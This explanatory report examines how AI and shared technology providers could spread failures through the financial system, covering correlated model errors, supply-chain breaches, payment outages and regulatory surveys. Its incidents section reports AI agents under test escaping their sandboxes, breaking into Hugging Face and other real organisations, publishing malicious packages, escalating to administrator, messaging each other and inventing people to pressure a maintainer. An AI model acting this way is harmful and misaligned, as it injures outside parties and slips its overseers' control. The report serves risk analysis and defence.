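Using a second AI developer helps protect an institution against an outage, a break-in at the first developer or a sudden loss of access, provided that the two developers do not rent from the same cloud company. It helps much less against mistakes that both developers' systems make.

Buying AI tools from different vendors may not reduce the risk that they fail together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which one company trains a model and others adapt it into specialised products. Commercial confidentiality can prevent the final customer from learning what these companies know about the model's risks. Two banks with fraud tools from different vendors may therefore be using the same model without realising that their tools share its faults.

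Retraining a model from a different random starting point does little to make its errors different. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two models that differed only in this way had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a model from a different family does not always reduce the overlap either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The most useful second model in that study was the one whose errors overlapped least with the first model's, regardless of family, though the study compared only six arrangements.

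A bank can measure this overlap on its own records. Suppose two models each miss 100 of 1,000 past frauds. If the misses were independent, about 10 frauds would get past both models. If 60 get past both, the second model catches only 40 of the 100 that the first missed. Supervisors could run the same test across banks to see which frauds would get past all of them.

Giving AI systems different sources of information probably protects better against a false story than using models from different developers. In Ross and colleagues' framework, mixing model families removes the errors that come from the family but leaves those that come from reading the same news. Two copies of one model with separate news sources might be safer against a forged announcement than two different models with the same source, though Ross and colleagues did not test this.

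Each bank has good reason to choose the best model available, and adding variety can reduce accuracy. Chen found that when three models of unequal quality voted on hard questions, they scored on average about 10 percentage points below the best of the three. A mixture of equally good models beat repeated answers from the single best one, but by only about 2.7 points. If a regulator made some banks use weaker models for variety, simultaneous errors might therefore become rarer, but everyday errors could increase.

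Checks that do not use a language model avoid much of this trade-off. If an employee must phone the customer before any transfer above £1 million to a new account, a forged invoice that gets past every model on the market will still fail unless the criminal also fools the employee.

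## AI-related security incidents since 2025

Since 2025, all three kinds of AI security failure have happened outside the laboratory. Spies have used AI to break into organisations, thieves have stolen from companies that make AI products, and AI agents have attacked companies that the agents' operators never meant them to contact. A single break-in at a supplier sometimes exposed hundreds of its customers. But the attackers mostly copied data and passwords, and none of the best-documented cases stopped a bank's payments.

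### A spying campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be a spying operation. It disclosed the operation that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributing it with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The spies used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of breaking in, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, including banks, but got into only a small number of them, as Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*.

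The campaign shows that attackers can hand over to AI most of the skilled labour that used to limit how many targets they could attack. It is weaker evidence that they can breach many targets at once, since most of the 30 targets seem to have kept the attackers out. The attackers only stole information. Spies usually want to stay unnoticed, so they had little reason to shut anything down.

Anthropic could detect and disrupt the campaign because the spies were using a model that ran on Anthropic's computers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer could have noticed.

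### Stolen keys to customers' data

Drift is an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft. Many customers connect it to the records they keep with Salesforce, a large software company. Each connection relies on a token, a digital key that lets one program access another without a password.

Thieves got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that the thieves used the tokens to copy customers' Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August. They then searched the data for more passwords and keys. Google later said it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

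On 20 August, Salesloft revoked the connections and Salesforce withdrew Drift from its marketplace, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign*. The main thefts had ended two days earlier. The two companies could lock the thieves out of hundreds of others because all the access ran through one product, Drift, which was also how the thieves had got in.

Salesloft had also said that the incident affected only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who work on threat intelligence at Google, reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for other connections and used some to read email in a very small number of accounts. The researchers advised all Drift customers to treat every token as compromised. Salesloft's statement had therefore wrongly reassured customers without a Salesforce connection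 for about a week.

Nothing suggests that the AI in Drift malfunctioned. An ordinary chat program with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the thieves. However, AI products tend to need a lot of access, because an assistant must be able to read a company's records to work with them. The incident partly met the first condition for a systemic event, because it reached hundreds of organisations at once but did not interrupt their services.

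### Compromised software for building AI services

LiteLLM is a free program that lets a company's software use more than 100 AI models through one format. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. These versions stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Customers who used the official packaged version were safe because it did not automatically install new releases from PyPI.

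LiteLLM's makers believe that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used on its own code. The same group had compromised Trivy on 19 March and tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. LiteLLM was therefore the third supplier the group had compromised in six days. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, confirmed that it had not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack.

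In August, the security company CloudSEK linked more than 2,500 organisations to the LiteLLM attack, based on about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. TechRadar (2026) reports that these organisations include the insurer Munich Re and the London Stock Exchange Group, which owns one of the world's largest clearing houses. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) notes that the total covers possible exposure and is not a count of victims.

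LiteLLM may not have been the main route. CPO Magazine reports that, according to another security company, SOCRadar, 95 per cent of the affected organisations had already been hit through Trivy. SOCRadar's earliest records date from 19 March, five days before the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared. If SOCRadar is right, what looks like a failure of AI software was mostly a failure of an ordinary security tool. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a third company, Resecurity, lists banking among the most affected sectors. None of these findings shows that anyone used stolen passwords to get into a bank's payment systems.

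The European Commission received the compromised version of Trivy through its normal software updates, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. On 19 March, the attackers obtained a key to the Commission's cloud accounts. Staff received the first alerts on 24 March and shut off the key the next day. By then, the attackers had used it to copy data from the websites of up to 71 clients of a shared hosting service, including at least 29 other EU bodies. A criminal group published the data on 28 March.

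No website went offline. The key had management rights that could have let the attackers into other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that they had used it that way. The same compromise of Trivy also reached LiteLLM, which makes the case relevant here even though it involved no AI product.

These attacks complicate the advice to install updates quickly. A bank that waited a day before installing each new version of LiteLLM would have avoided the malicious versions in March. But waiting would also leave the bank exposed for that day to any flaw that a genuine update fixes, and attackers may need only hours to exploit it.

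LiteLLM strengthened its defences after March, but on 21 October its own release system built, signed and published another malicious version. Customers who checked the digital signature would therefore have had no warning. LiteLLM withdrew the version the same day and said that the attackers had to defeat several independent controls. It did not say how many organisations were affected.

LiteLLM now plans to give customers fixes for the most severe flaws before releasing the fixes publicly, because AI agents can use a public patch to work out an attack. This would shorten the "unpatchable time window" that the European Systemic Risk Board described, at least for organisations that receive the fixes early.

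Break-ins at suppliers can also weaken developers' restrictions on dangerous models. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that unauthorised users used information from a data breach to help them gain access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders. A bank that counts on attackers not having the newest models therefore also relies on the security of the developer's suppliers.

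### AI agents that attacked outside companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website many developers use to share AI models and data. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had given them very difficult hacking exercises in an environment that it had tried to seal off from the internet. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

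Over several days, they ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied some private data and collected passwords. They also took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. An unreleased research model did most of this.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They removed the access they knew about and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring did not issue an alert until 19 July. In a separate test, another model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator,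 according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Many of the agents gained nothing from the break-in because they already had the answers they needed. They continued because they wrongly believed the marking system would also check how they had found the answers.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords. It still did not know which model had attacked it or who was responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. A bank in the same position would have had to decide whether to shut down its systems without knowing whether it faced a criminal, a foreign state or a test that had gone out of control.

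The attack does not seem to have spread through the models, data and software that Hugging Face distributes. The company found no sign that the agents had altered the models and data it offers to the public, and it verified that its published software was clean. But on 16 July it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data. OpenAI later reported that agents had copied some private test data hosted on Hugging Face into a public dataset. If the agents had tampered with a popular model, every company that downloaded it could have received the altered version, as happened to LiteLLM's users.

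During its recovery, Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders, but the models blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. A bank that planned to use a commercial model in an emergency could also have its requests blocked.

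After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. In one case, Claude published a malicious program on PyPI that ran on 15 real computers, and used what it stole from one of them to get into a security company's systems. PyPI's automatic checks removed the program after about an hour. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

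Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational mistakes than to misbehaviour by the models. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away good evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated repeat of the PyPI case, the model responsible was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

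In July, agents being tested by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI found no resulting harm.

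On 4 August, the Institute and a second testing organisation both disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to break into outside systems and had sometimes succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI (2026) attributed its models' incidents to a combination of test settings and growing capabilities.

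These cases suggest that agents can do serious damage while pursuing a task that somebody legitimately gave them. They are poor evidence of how often a bank's own agents would misbehave, because the testers had told the models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that customers normally get. A bank's payment agent would not be told to hack anything and should have its safeguards on.

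### Figures on the speed and number of attacks

Individual incidents cannot show whether attacks are getting faster or more common. Using data from the website Zero Day Clock, Adrian and colleagues chart a marked fall in time-to-exploit and a sharp rise in the zero-day rate from 2018 to early 2026. If both trends are real, a growing share of attacks comes before a bank could have installed any patch.

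Part of the change may arise because these averages can include only flaws that attackers have already exploited. Suppose attackers always exploit half of these flaws after 10 days and the other half after 700. The average would be 355 days for flaws disclosed in 2018, but only 10 days for flaws disclosed this spring, because attackers would not have exploited the second half yet. If the chart groups flaws by year of disclosure, its most recent points look worse than they should on both measures.

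The chart also starts years before AI models could write working exploits, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole trend. The tests in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's public fixes into exploits are more direct evidence that AI shortens the time.

CrowdStrike found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine, down from 48 minutes in 2024. That is a fall of about 40 per cent. Adrian and colleagues call it a 65 per cent reduction, but 65 per cent is the increase in speed.

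The average also leaves out intruders whom defenders stop on the first machine. Suppose four intruders would need 10, 20, 30 and 100 minutes to move to a second machine, an average of 40. If defenders improve and catch anyone who takes longer than 45 minutes, the slowest intruder is no longer counted and the average falls to 20. A shorter average can therefore result from better defence as well as from faster attackers.

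CrowdStrike also reports that activity by attackers who use AI rose 89 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Some of these attackers were probably already active before they started using AI, so the figure could have risen even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

The number of attempted attacks can also rise without more of them succeeding. For example, 1,000 attempts with a 2 per cent success rate result in 20 break-ins, while 89 per cent more attempts with a 1 per cent success rate result in about 19. Cheap AI might well have this effect by attracting less skilled attackers, although it could also raise the success rate.

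Security companies mainly see attacks on their own customers and what turns up in stolen data. Because they sell protection against the threats they describe, they have a reason to publicise large numbers, such as the 2,500 organisations linked to LiteLLM. But their figures can also be too low. The organisations that Claude broke into could not report attacks they had not noticed, and banks have good reason to keep small breaches quiet.

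### Ordinary failings and near misses

As of early December 2026, no AI-related incident had caused a financial crisis. A crisis would be hard to miss, and in late November the Bank of England was still describing the danger as a possibility.

Basic security failings also explain much of what went wrong. Claude got into real companies through weak passwords and other well-known weaknesses. OpenAI's agents started their attack on Hugging Face with passwords left exposed on the internet, though they had to exploit new flaws to get further. Aqua Security had not finished cleaning up after an earlier break-in. On this reading, institutions mainly need to do ordinary security properly. The AI Security Institute gives much the same advice, although it thinks the basics matter more as AI advances.

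Others reply that the near misses are the relevant evidence. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". The AI Security Institute says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued.

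Ordinary security failings also become more dangerous when attackers can find and exploit them with little effort. The model that broke off its attack had scanned about 9,000 targets before finding one it could break into. Criminals have scanned the internet automatically for decades, but a skilled person usually had to take over once the scan found something. If an agent can do both jobs, a small bank with a weak password is no longer safe just because it is not worth an expert's time.

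The argument that incidents are becoming more frequent is weaker. Reports clustered in the summer of 2026 partly because Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. When Anthropic widened its review to about 481 million transcripts, it found no further incidents as serious as the first four.

These incidents give no direct evidence of a coming financial crisis, as sceptics point out, but they do undermine the idea that attacks on institutions stay local. The thefts through Drift and Trivy each reached many organisations through a single supplier, which is the hardest part of the first condition to meet. The other two conditions remain almost untested because the thieves and spies were not trying to stop anyone's services. Older outages at shared providers are more useful evidence on those two conditions, since many of them did stop services.

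## What earlier failures of shared providers did to institutions

When a shared provider fails, its customers lose a service while similar institutions with other suppliers carry on, so researchers can compare the two groups much as they would in an experiment. Failures unrelated to AI are useful evidence of what happens after the first shock, because a bank that cannot send payments has the same problem whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an overheated data centre.

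### A cyberattack on a supplier to US banks

The best evidence comes from a multi-day cyberattack on a technology company that US banks used to send payments. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) traces the attack's effects through confidential records of payments, loans and reserves. The paper does not disclose the company's name or the date and nature of the attack.

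More than 50 banks lost their usual connection to Fedwire when the company discovered the attack and disconnected its servers. They could still send payments through a website or by telephone, but these routes were slow. By telephone, only staff with prior authorisation could submit payments, usually no more than three at a time. On the first day, 74 per cent of the affected banks sent at least one payment, compared with 93 per cent on a normal day. The banks could not switch to a rival supplier, because the suppliers' systems are incompatible and buying a second one costs too much.

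Because payments also rise and fall for ordinary reasons, Kotidis and Schreft measured how much each affected bank's payments had changed from the same weekday a week earlier. They compared this with the change at banks that did not use the company but were paying the same recipients. On this measure, the attack cut the number of payments the company's customers sent on the first day by 33 per cent, and their value by 46 per cent. It cut the value by an average of 20 per cent over the middle days and by 18 per cent on the last day.

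The affected banks normally sent only 0.7 per cent of the value of all Fedwire payments, so the share of the first day's payments that went missing was

0.46 × 0.7% ≈ 0.32%

If the banks had found no other way to pay, the whole 0.7 per cent would have gone unpaid. Kotidis and Schreft conclude that contingency plans cut the effect by more than half.

That may be too generous. The total value that these banks sent on the first day was 72 per cent lower than a week earlier, and the fall was similar compared with other weeks and the year before. One likely reason for the gap is that the 46 per cent figure comes from changes in the logarithm of payments between pairs of banks. Zero has no logarithm, so the calculation would normally leave out pairs whose payments stopped completely. If 72 per cent is closer to the truth, the contingency plans saved little more than a quarter of the payments, and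 payments worth about 0.5 per cent of Fedwire's value were not sent. By either estimate, the loss was small for the system as a whole.

The supplier's repairs may also have helped less than Kotidis and Schreft suggest. They estimate that reconnecting some banks cut the disruption on the last day by 62 per cent, based on the banks still waiting, which were sending 46 per cent less than normal. But in the middle days, when the supplier had reconnected almost no banks, the fall was only 20 per cent, so the banks still waiting at the end may have been the ones that coped worst.

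The Federal Reserve helped a little by keeping Fedwire open into the evening. The affected banks sent 13 per cent of the value of their first day's payments after the normal close. Without those payments, the estimated fall in value would have been 51 per cent instead of 46. The extra hours did not change the fall in the number of payments, because the banks used the time for their largest payments.

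### The effect on other banks

Banks that had never dealt with the supplier also ran short of money because of the attack. Kotidis and Schreft measured each bank's exposure as the share of its incoming payments that normally came from the supplier's customers. The average exposure among exposed banks was 15 per cent. On the first day, each extra percentage point of exposure was associated with a fall of about 0.7 per cent in incoming payments from those customers, which implies a fall of about a tenth for a bank with average exposure. The effect was almost twice as large at small banks as at large ones.

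The exposed banks covered the shortfall in different ways, depending on their size. Small banks were more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to solvent banks that are short of cash. Some larger banks borrowed more in the federal funds market, where banks lend each other reserves, and the largest drew on their own reserves. Kotidis and Schreft call the shortfall material because borrowing and running down reserves both cost money. The estimated effect on small banks is modest, though. Among small banks that had not been borrowing from the discount window or the federal funds market, each extra percentage point of exposure raised the chance of using the discount window by about 0.03 percentage points on the first day. At 15 per cent exposure, the increase is less than half a percentage point.

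Exposed banks also used Fedwire's extra hours to catch up, and Kotidis and Schreft conclude that the disruption spread no further. However, they estimate that a bank with average exposure sent about 3.5 per cent less in payments on the first day. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the drop during normal hours alone met it. The data are therefore at least as consistent with a small further effect as with none.

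The 2023 paper found that a bank's size made almost no difference to how far its payments fell when it lost the supplier. However, the journal version of *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) reports that large banks performed better. If so, an attack on a supplier to small banks would be harder to absorb than the 2023 results suggest.

### Other shared providers

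Other failures have less detailed data, but they can be compared on a few points.

| Failure | Reach | Duration | Main substitute | Knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US payment supplier | More than 50 banks | Several days | Website and telephone | Other banks short of cash |
| Bank of England, August 2023 | Banks sending large sterling payments | Hours | None | Late payments |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Hospitals, doctors and pharmacies across the US | Weeks | Rival processors, paper | Hospitals short of cash |
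| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million computers | Hours to days | Manual work | Cancelled flights and operations |
| TARGET, February 2025 | Banks across the euro area | Most of a day | None | Late wages and benefits |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Over 1,000 companies | Under a day | Few | Payment and trading apps down |
| Amazon Web Services, March 2026 | Customers in the Gulf | Months for some | Bank branches, other regions | Banking and payments disrupted |

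CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed fewer than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all*), but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Illusion of Five Nines*, yet Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million. Withdrawing the update prevented new crashes, but staff still had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

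Banks mostly recovered faster. Fortune (2024) reported that at least two major South African banks had trouble with card payments or cash machines but restored services within hours, and that trading on the London Stock Exchange continued. The update also disrupted appointments and patient records at most doctors' offices in England, and some hospitals in northern Germany cancelled that day's planned operations, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘A disturbing reminder of vulnerability’*.

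The attack on Change Healthcare did more lasting harm. The company, owned by UnitedHealth, passes bills from hospitals, doctors and pharmacies to American health insurers. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress in May 2024 that the attackers had used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. Hospitals kept treating patients, but for weeks they had trouble billing for the care. In an American Hospital Association survey in March 2024, 94 per cent of responding hospitals reported financial damage.

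The hospitals' position resembled a bank's liquidity problem, since insurers still owed them the money but they needed cash for wages. UnitedHealth responded somewhat as a central bank would, providing more than $6.5 billion in loans and early payments by the time Witty testified. A smaller owner could not have provided that much, and no public institution had a standing duty to do so.

Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, had an outage in October 2025 when an error in the system that programs use to look up addresses left them unable to find one of its main databases. The outage began at the company's oldest and largest site, in northern Virginia. It affected payment companies and trading applications among many others, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025* (2025). In May 2026, a cooling failure at the same site disrupted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase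 for about seven hours, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026). Customers can guard against overheating by keeping copies of their systems in several buildings, but this is little help if all the copies need the same database.

Rented AI models may be harder to restore than ordinary cloud services. The monitoring company ThousandEyes, quoted by CRN, says AI models need specialised, scarce hardware, so a provider cannot quickly move the work to spare machines. In June 2026, Google took almost 15 hours to fully restore its Gemini models.

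### Payment systems that stopped

Banks had no substitute for the Bank of England's settlement system or for TARGET, the euro area's group of settlement systems, so they had to wait when either failed. Adrian and colleagues cite both failures as evidence that an operational fault can spill over into core markets. The Bank of England restored its system and settled the delayed payments the same day. In the euro area, a hardware fault stopped settlement for most of 27 February 2025, and some people received wages, pensions or benefits late. Both operators worked into the evening to clear the backlog.

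In October 2023, the system through which many Japanese banks pay one another failed for two days after engineers replaced some of its computers. It was the worst failure in the system's 50 years and delayed between 1.4 million and 2 million outgoing payments, according to ThousandEyes.

The following month, The Clearing House, which processes wages and other routine payments for US banks, sent some payment instructions with the customers' names and account numbers hidden. Its computers were working, but the banks could not tell whom to pay. They had to identify the affected payments and send them again. Some customers were still waiting for their wages five days after the error, according to CBS News' *Some bank customers still can't get their paychecks as direct-deposit woes persist*. This fairly simple data error took longer to correct than either European outage.

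### Failures in 2026

The largest case of 2026 was a deliberate physical attack. In early March, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near another data centre in Bahrain damaged it, according to AWS's account in Fortune (2026). Kahn (2026) reported that the resulting outages affected banking and payments.

Cloud companies spread their customers' data across several buildings so that service can continue if one fails. The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres defeated this protection by damaging several buildings at once, as Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its mobile app and call centre and sent customers with urgent business to its branches. *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* (IBTimes UK, 2026) pointed out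 that this was little use to workers who relied on their phones to get their wages and send money home.

Moving elsewhere was slow. The software company Salesforce took almost four weeks to transfer its customers' data from the region to Sweden. The AWS region in the Emirates still could not reliably support customers' applications when IncidentHub (2026) reviewed the first half of the year. A bank with copies ready in another country could have moved much faster if the law let it keep its data there.

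A software bug at JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, slowed transactions on Monday 16 November. Users reported problems from 11.30 a.m. (Hammer, 2026, *JPMorgan-Panne löst Bankenstörung in den USA aus!*), and the bank said that transactions were normal again by about 6.30 p.m. (IBTimes UK, *US Bank Outages*). Customers of other banks also had to wait for payments that involved JPMorgan, even though their own banks' systems were working (Business Standard, *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*).

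JPMorgan told reporters that the disruption was "not a systemic issue", according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. Its shares were down 2.6 per cent that afternoon, but Bank of America's were down 2.4 per cent and Wells Fargo's 2.2 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *JPMorgan works to fix ‘technical issue’ that triggers online banking delays*. Investors may have feared that the problem would spread, but an unrelated fall in bank shares would have produced the same pattern. None of these reports indicates that JPMorgan's large payments through Fedwire stopped, so the episode does not test the simulation of a day-long outage at a top-five bank.

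### Luck and resilience

None of these failures became a financial crisis, mainly because money arrived late but did not disappear. Records survived or staff could reconstruct them, so customers had little reason to think their bank was insolvent, and lenders had little reason to refuse it credit. Most of the payment failures also ended within a day or two, before cash shortages could turn into losses.

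Some of this was resilience, protection that would also have been there on a worse day. The Federal Reserve can keep Fedwire open late and lend through the discount window no matter which supplier fails. The largest US banks must hold extra liquid assets, which helped them absorb the missing payments. Such protection can still run short in a market panic, when banks need their reserves for other things.

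It was lucky that none of the largest American banks, which send most of Fedwire's payments, used the supplier that Kotidis and Schreft studied. If the supplier's customers had normally sent a third of Fedwire's value, the same 46 per cent fall would have cut the total value of the day's payments by about 15 per cent instead of 0.32 per cent. The telephone route might also have been inadequate. Fifty banks can perhaps take turns reading out three payments per call, but the largest banks send far too many payments for that.

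Timing also helped. CrowdStrike's update went out on a Friday, which gave many companies a weekend to repair their machines. In November 2026, a Microsoft outage that disrupted Outlook and Teams ended on a Saturday, two days before JPMorgan's bug. If the two had overlapped, banks that use those programs would have had more trouble coordinating their response.

The record is also too short to be very reassuring. If there had been ten serious failures like these, each with a 20 per cent chance of causing a crisis, there would still be about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) that none of them caused one. Smaller failures are much more common (IncidentHub counted 1,139 outages at cloud providers in May 2026 alone), but few of them test whether banks can survive without a payment system.

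### The IMF's finding in 2024 and later evidence

In April 2024, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues at the IMF wrote that cyber incidents had "thus far" not been systemic. Their data covered more than 170,000 incidents at about 90,000 companies. The median reported direct loss was about $0.4 million, and three-quarters of losses were below $2.8 million. But they estimated that about once every ten years, the worst incident at a financial firm in a given country would cost the firm around $2.2 billion.

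These figures cover only the victims' own losses and leave out the harm to other firms, which is what could make an incident systemic.

The failures since April 2024 have not overturned the finding, but there is now more evidence of how much damage an attack on a shared provider could do. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) models catastrophic attacks on such providers and finds potential losses up to about 60 times as large as those from routine incidents, mostly because business would stop. Like the contagion simulations, these scenarios estimate how large the losses could be, but not how likely they are.

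### How an attacker differs from an accident

Eisenbach and colleagues point out that an attack differs from a random accident because the attacker can choose both the target and the timing. Someone who wanted to stop payments could look for a supplier that serves the largest banks and wait for the end of the month or a market panic. AI could make that search easier and let a small group prepare attacks on several suppliers at once.

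An attacker can also adapt. The banks in Kotidis and Schreft's study recovered partly because Fedwire's website and telephone line still worked. An attacker who knew this could lock staff out of both first, or strike again after the supplier had reconnected its customers. Drone activity disrupted the AWS site in Bahrain for a second time on 23 March, three weeks after the first strike.

Recovering from an attack can take longer than recovering from a faulty update, even if the attacker never returns. CrowdStrike knew which update had caused the crashes and could withdraw it at once. The supplier to the US banks had to make sure its systems were free of malicious software before reconnecting customers, and had reconnected only 8 per cent of them by the evening before the last day of the outage. An attacker using AI to hide in several places could make that check take longer.

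Causing such widespread disruption may be harder for an attacker than accidents suggest. CrowdStrike's update reached 8.5 million computers because their owners had already given the company deep access. An outsider would first have to take over a provider's update channel, as the attackers behind NotPetya did with Ukrainian accounting software. Many attackers also have reasons to stop short of a crisis. A ransomware gang needs victims that can still pay, and a government that attacked another country's banks might damage its own banks. But if attacks become cheaper, more people without such strong reasons for restraint could carry them out.

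## Surveys and registers of who depends on whom

How far a failure at an AI company would spread depends on how many institutions rely on it and what they use it for. Regulators find this out mainly by surveying firms and, in the European Union, by also requiring them to keep a register of their technology contracts. The surveys show heavy dependence on a few cloud companies and growing dependence on a few AI developers. Neither the surveys nor the registers reliably identify the companies that a bank's suppliers themselves rely on.

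### The 2026 British survey

Some of the most detailed figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of the subject by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The two regulators published it on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full survey. The survey was voluntary and open to all firms, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, so well under 1 per cent of them replied.

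Of the firms that replied, 86 per cent were using AI, up from 75 per cent in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the two figures are not strictly comparable, because different firms answered and the regulators changed the scope of the questions. Only 118 firms took part in 2024, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

Firms that use AI probably also had more reason to answer. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* compares the regulators' 75 per cent with a government survey from early 2025, in which only 21 per cent of financial and property firms had adopted AI. Large firms adopt AI more often than small ones, which may explain much of the gap. The 86 per cent is therefore a poor estimate for the whole sector. It may be a better guide to the largest institutions, which matter most for financial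 stability, but it is of little use for judging the small banks that cheap automated attacks would probably hit first.

In the full survey, 80 per cent of firms had deployed AI agents, mostly to advise people who then made the decision. Only 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 per cent expected to let agents make trades or start payments within the next year. Few of these firms therefore yet face the risk of an agent sending a batch of payments twice.

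Such figures also depend on what counts as an agent. Only 13 per cent of financial institutions in Hong Kong had implemented "agentic AI", according to *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026). Hong Kong's banks may be that far behind Britain's, but a narrower definition of an agent could produce much of the gap. Even within Britain, firms define an AI "use case" inconsistently, a member of the AI consortium that advises the Bank of England said in June.

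### Who supplies the AI

Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the AI systems that British firms reported in 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the share rose from 35 to 53 per cent among systems that firms rated as highly important to their business. The number of these systems also grew, so the number from outside suppliers must have risen by more than half. Some of that increase may reflect the larger number of firms that answered.

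The 53 per cent figure reflects a small group of firms more than the whole industry. Ten firms reported 62 per cent of all the important systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If those ten bought 70 per cent of their important systems from outside and the other firms bought 25 per cent, the average would be 53 per cent, and the largest firms would be the most exposed to their suppliers. The average would also be 53 per cent if the ten bought 40 per cent and the others 74 per cent, but then the smaller firms would be the most exposed.

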